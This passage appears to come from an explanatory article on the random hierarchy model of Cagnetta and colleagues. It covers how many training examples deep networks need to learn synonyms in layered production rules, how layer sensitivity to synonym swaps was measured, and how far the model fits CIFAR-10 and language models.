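The formula for the number of examples follows from comparing the two. In the task with 8 classes and 3 levels, a class can lead to a pair of symbols at a given position in 8³ = 512 ways, because each level offers eight choices. These are spread over 64 possible pairs, so each pair can arise in about eight ways. Since the production rules are random, the actual number typically differs from eight by about √8, or 35%, and this variation is the real difference between pairs that are not synonyms.

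In a sample of 512 strings, each of the 512 combinations of a class and a pair occurs about once, and chance variation in the counts is about 100%. With 4,096 strings, each combination occurs about eight times and chance variation falls to 35%, the same size as the real differences. In general, chance variation equals the real differences when the number of examples is n × m^L, which is also the number deep networks needed in the experiments.

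Cagnetta and colleagues also analysed a simplified one-hidden-layer network that receives only one group of symbols. They proved that the first training step changes the weights for each group according to how often it occurs with each class. With enough data, synonyms receive the same weight change, so the hidden units respond to them in the same way.

To check whether full networks do this, they replaced all the groups at one level with random synonyms and measured how much each layer's activations changed. They divided this change by the average difference in activations between two unrelated strings. A result near 1 means swapping synonyms changes the layer's activations as much as switching to an unrelated string, while near 0 the layer represents synonyms almost identically.

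With few training examples, the second layer was highly sensitive to swaps of the lowest-level synonyms. This sensitivity fell towards 0 at about the sample size where the network began to classify new strings correctly. Sensitivity to synonyms one level up fell in the same way from the third layer onwards, and so on for higher levels, so the network's layers matched the levels of the production rules. The network learned all the levels at about the same sample size, rather than one after another.

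Cagnetta and colleagues then made every group of symbols equally common in every class. The data still came from layers of production rules, and the deep networks still had a suitable structure, but they could no longer learn the task. With more than two symbols, they did little better than guessing even after training on over 90% of all possible strings. Parity is a special case of this task. A compact layered description is therefore not enough for depth to improve accuracy. The intermediate concepts must also produce patterns in the data that training can detect.

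In this model, rules do explain the gain from depth. A deep network classifies a new string correctly because it treats the string's parts like synonyms it has already encountered. This explanation implies which cases depth should help with, the hidden layers' measured sensitivities match it, and the gain disappears when its cause is removed. However, the researchers wrote the rules first and then checked whether the network's layers followed them, which is much easier than extracting unknown rules from a network.

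Exploiting the rules may not require many layers, because the benefit comes from grouping similar patterns, and a deep network is one way of learning to do that. For one version of the model, Cagnetta and colleagues calculate that a program that explicitly groups similar patterns could identify the lowest-level synonyms from only n^(1/2) × m^L examples, or about 1,450 instead of 4,096.

### From artificial strings to natural data

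Photographs and text don't come with a list of production rules, so researchers have to guess the number of levels and synonyms. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, and estimate that a network needs between about 1,000 and 30,000 training images. They note that this is comparable to what modern networks need. The agreement is weak evidence, because the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. The formula gives 250 images for two levels and 5 synonyms, but about 500,000 for four levels and 15 synonyms, which is ten times the size of the training set.

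The model also leaves out much of what makes natural data difficult. Its parts always occupy fixed positions, all synonyms are equally common, and there are no errors. Each group of symbols has only one meaning, whereas "bank" can mean the edge of a river or a financial institution, depending on words far away. Cagnetta and colleagues propose adding noise and uneven frequencies to the model and testing whether language models learn to treat synonyms alike.

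Some results on natural data fit the model. Urban, Caruana and others found that good copies of deep networks on CIFAR-10 needed several convolutional layers, though fewer than the originals. One would expect this if photographs had a few levels of interchangeable parts, but the experiment didn't test how the networks treat such parts.

The skip-gram rules that Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues extracted from GPT-2 small in 2025 look more like production rules, since many different pairs of simpler features can activate the same feature, much as several pairs of symbols can stand for D. The researchers also found exceptions, in which another word suppresses a feature. The random hierarchy model has no such exceptions, because its synonyms work in every context.

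The evidence on how language models use their layers is less favourable. If each layer handled one level of a hierarchy, problems with more levels should depend on later layers, but Csordás, Manning and Potts found that questions with more steps did not. Steps in a question are not levels of grammar, though, and a model might handle all the grammar in its early layers. The production rules of language could then explain why a model with several layers is more accurate than one with a single layer, but not what a model gains by going from 40 layers to 80.
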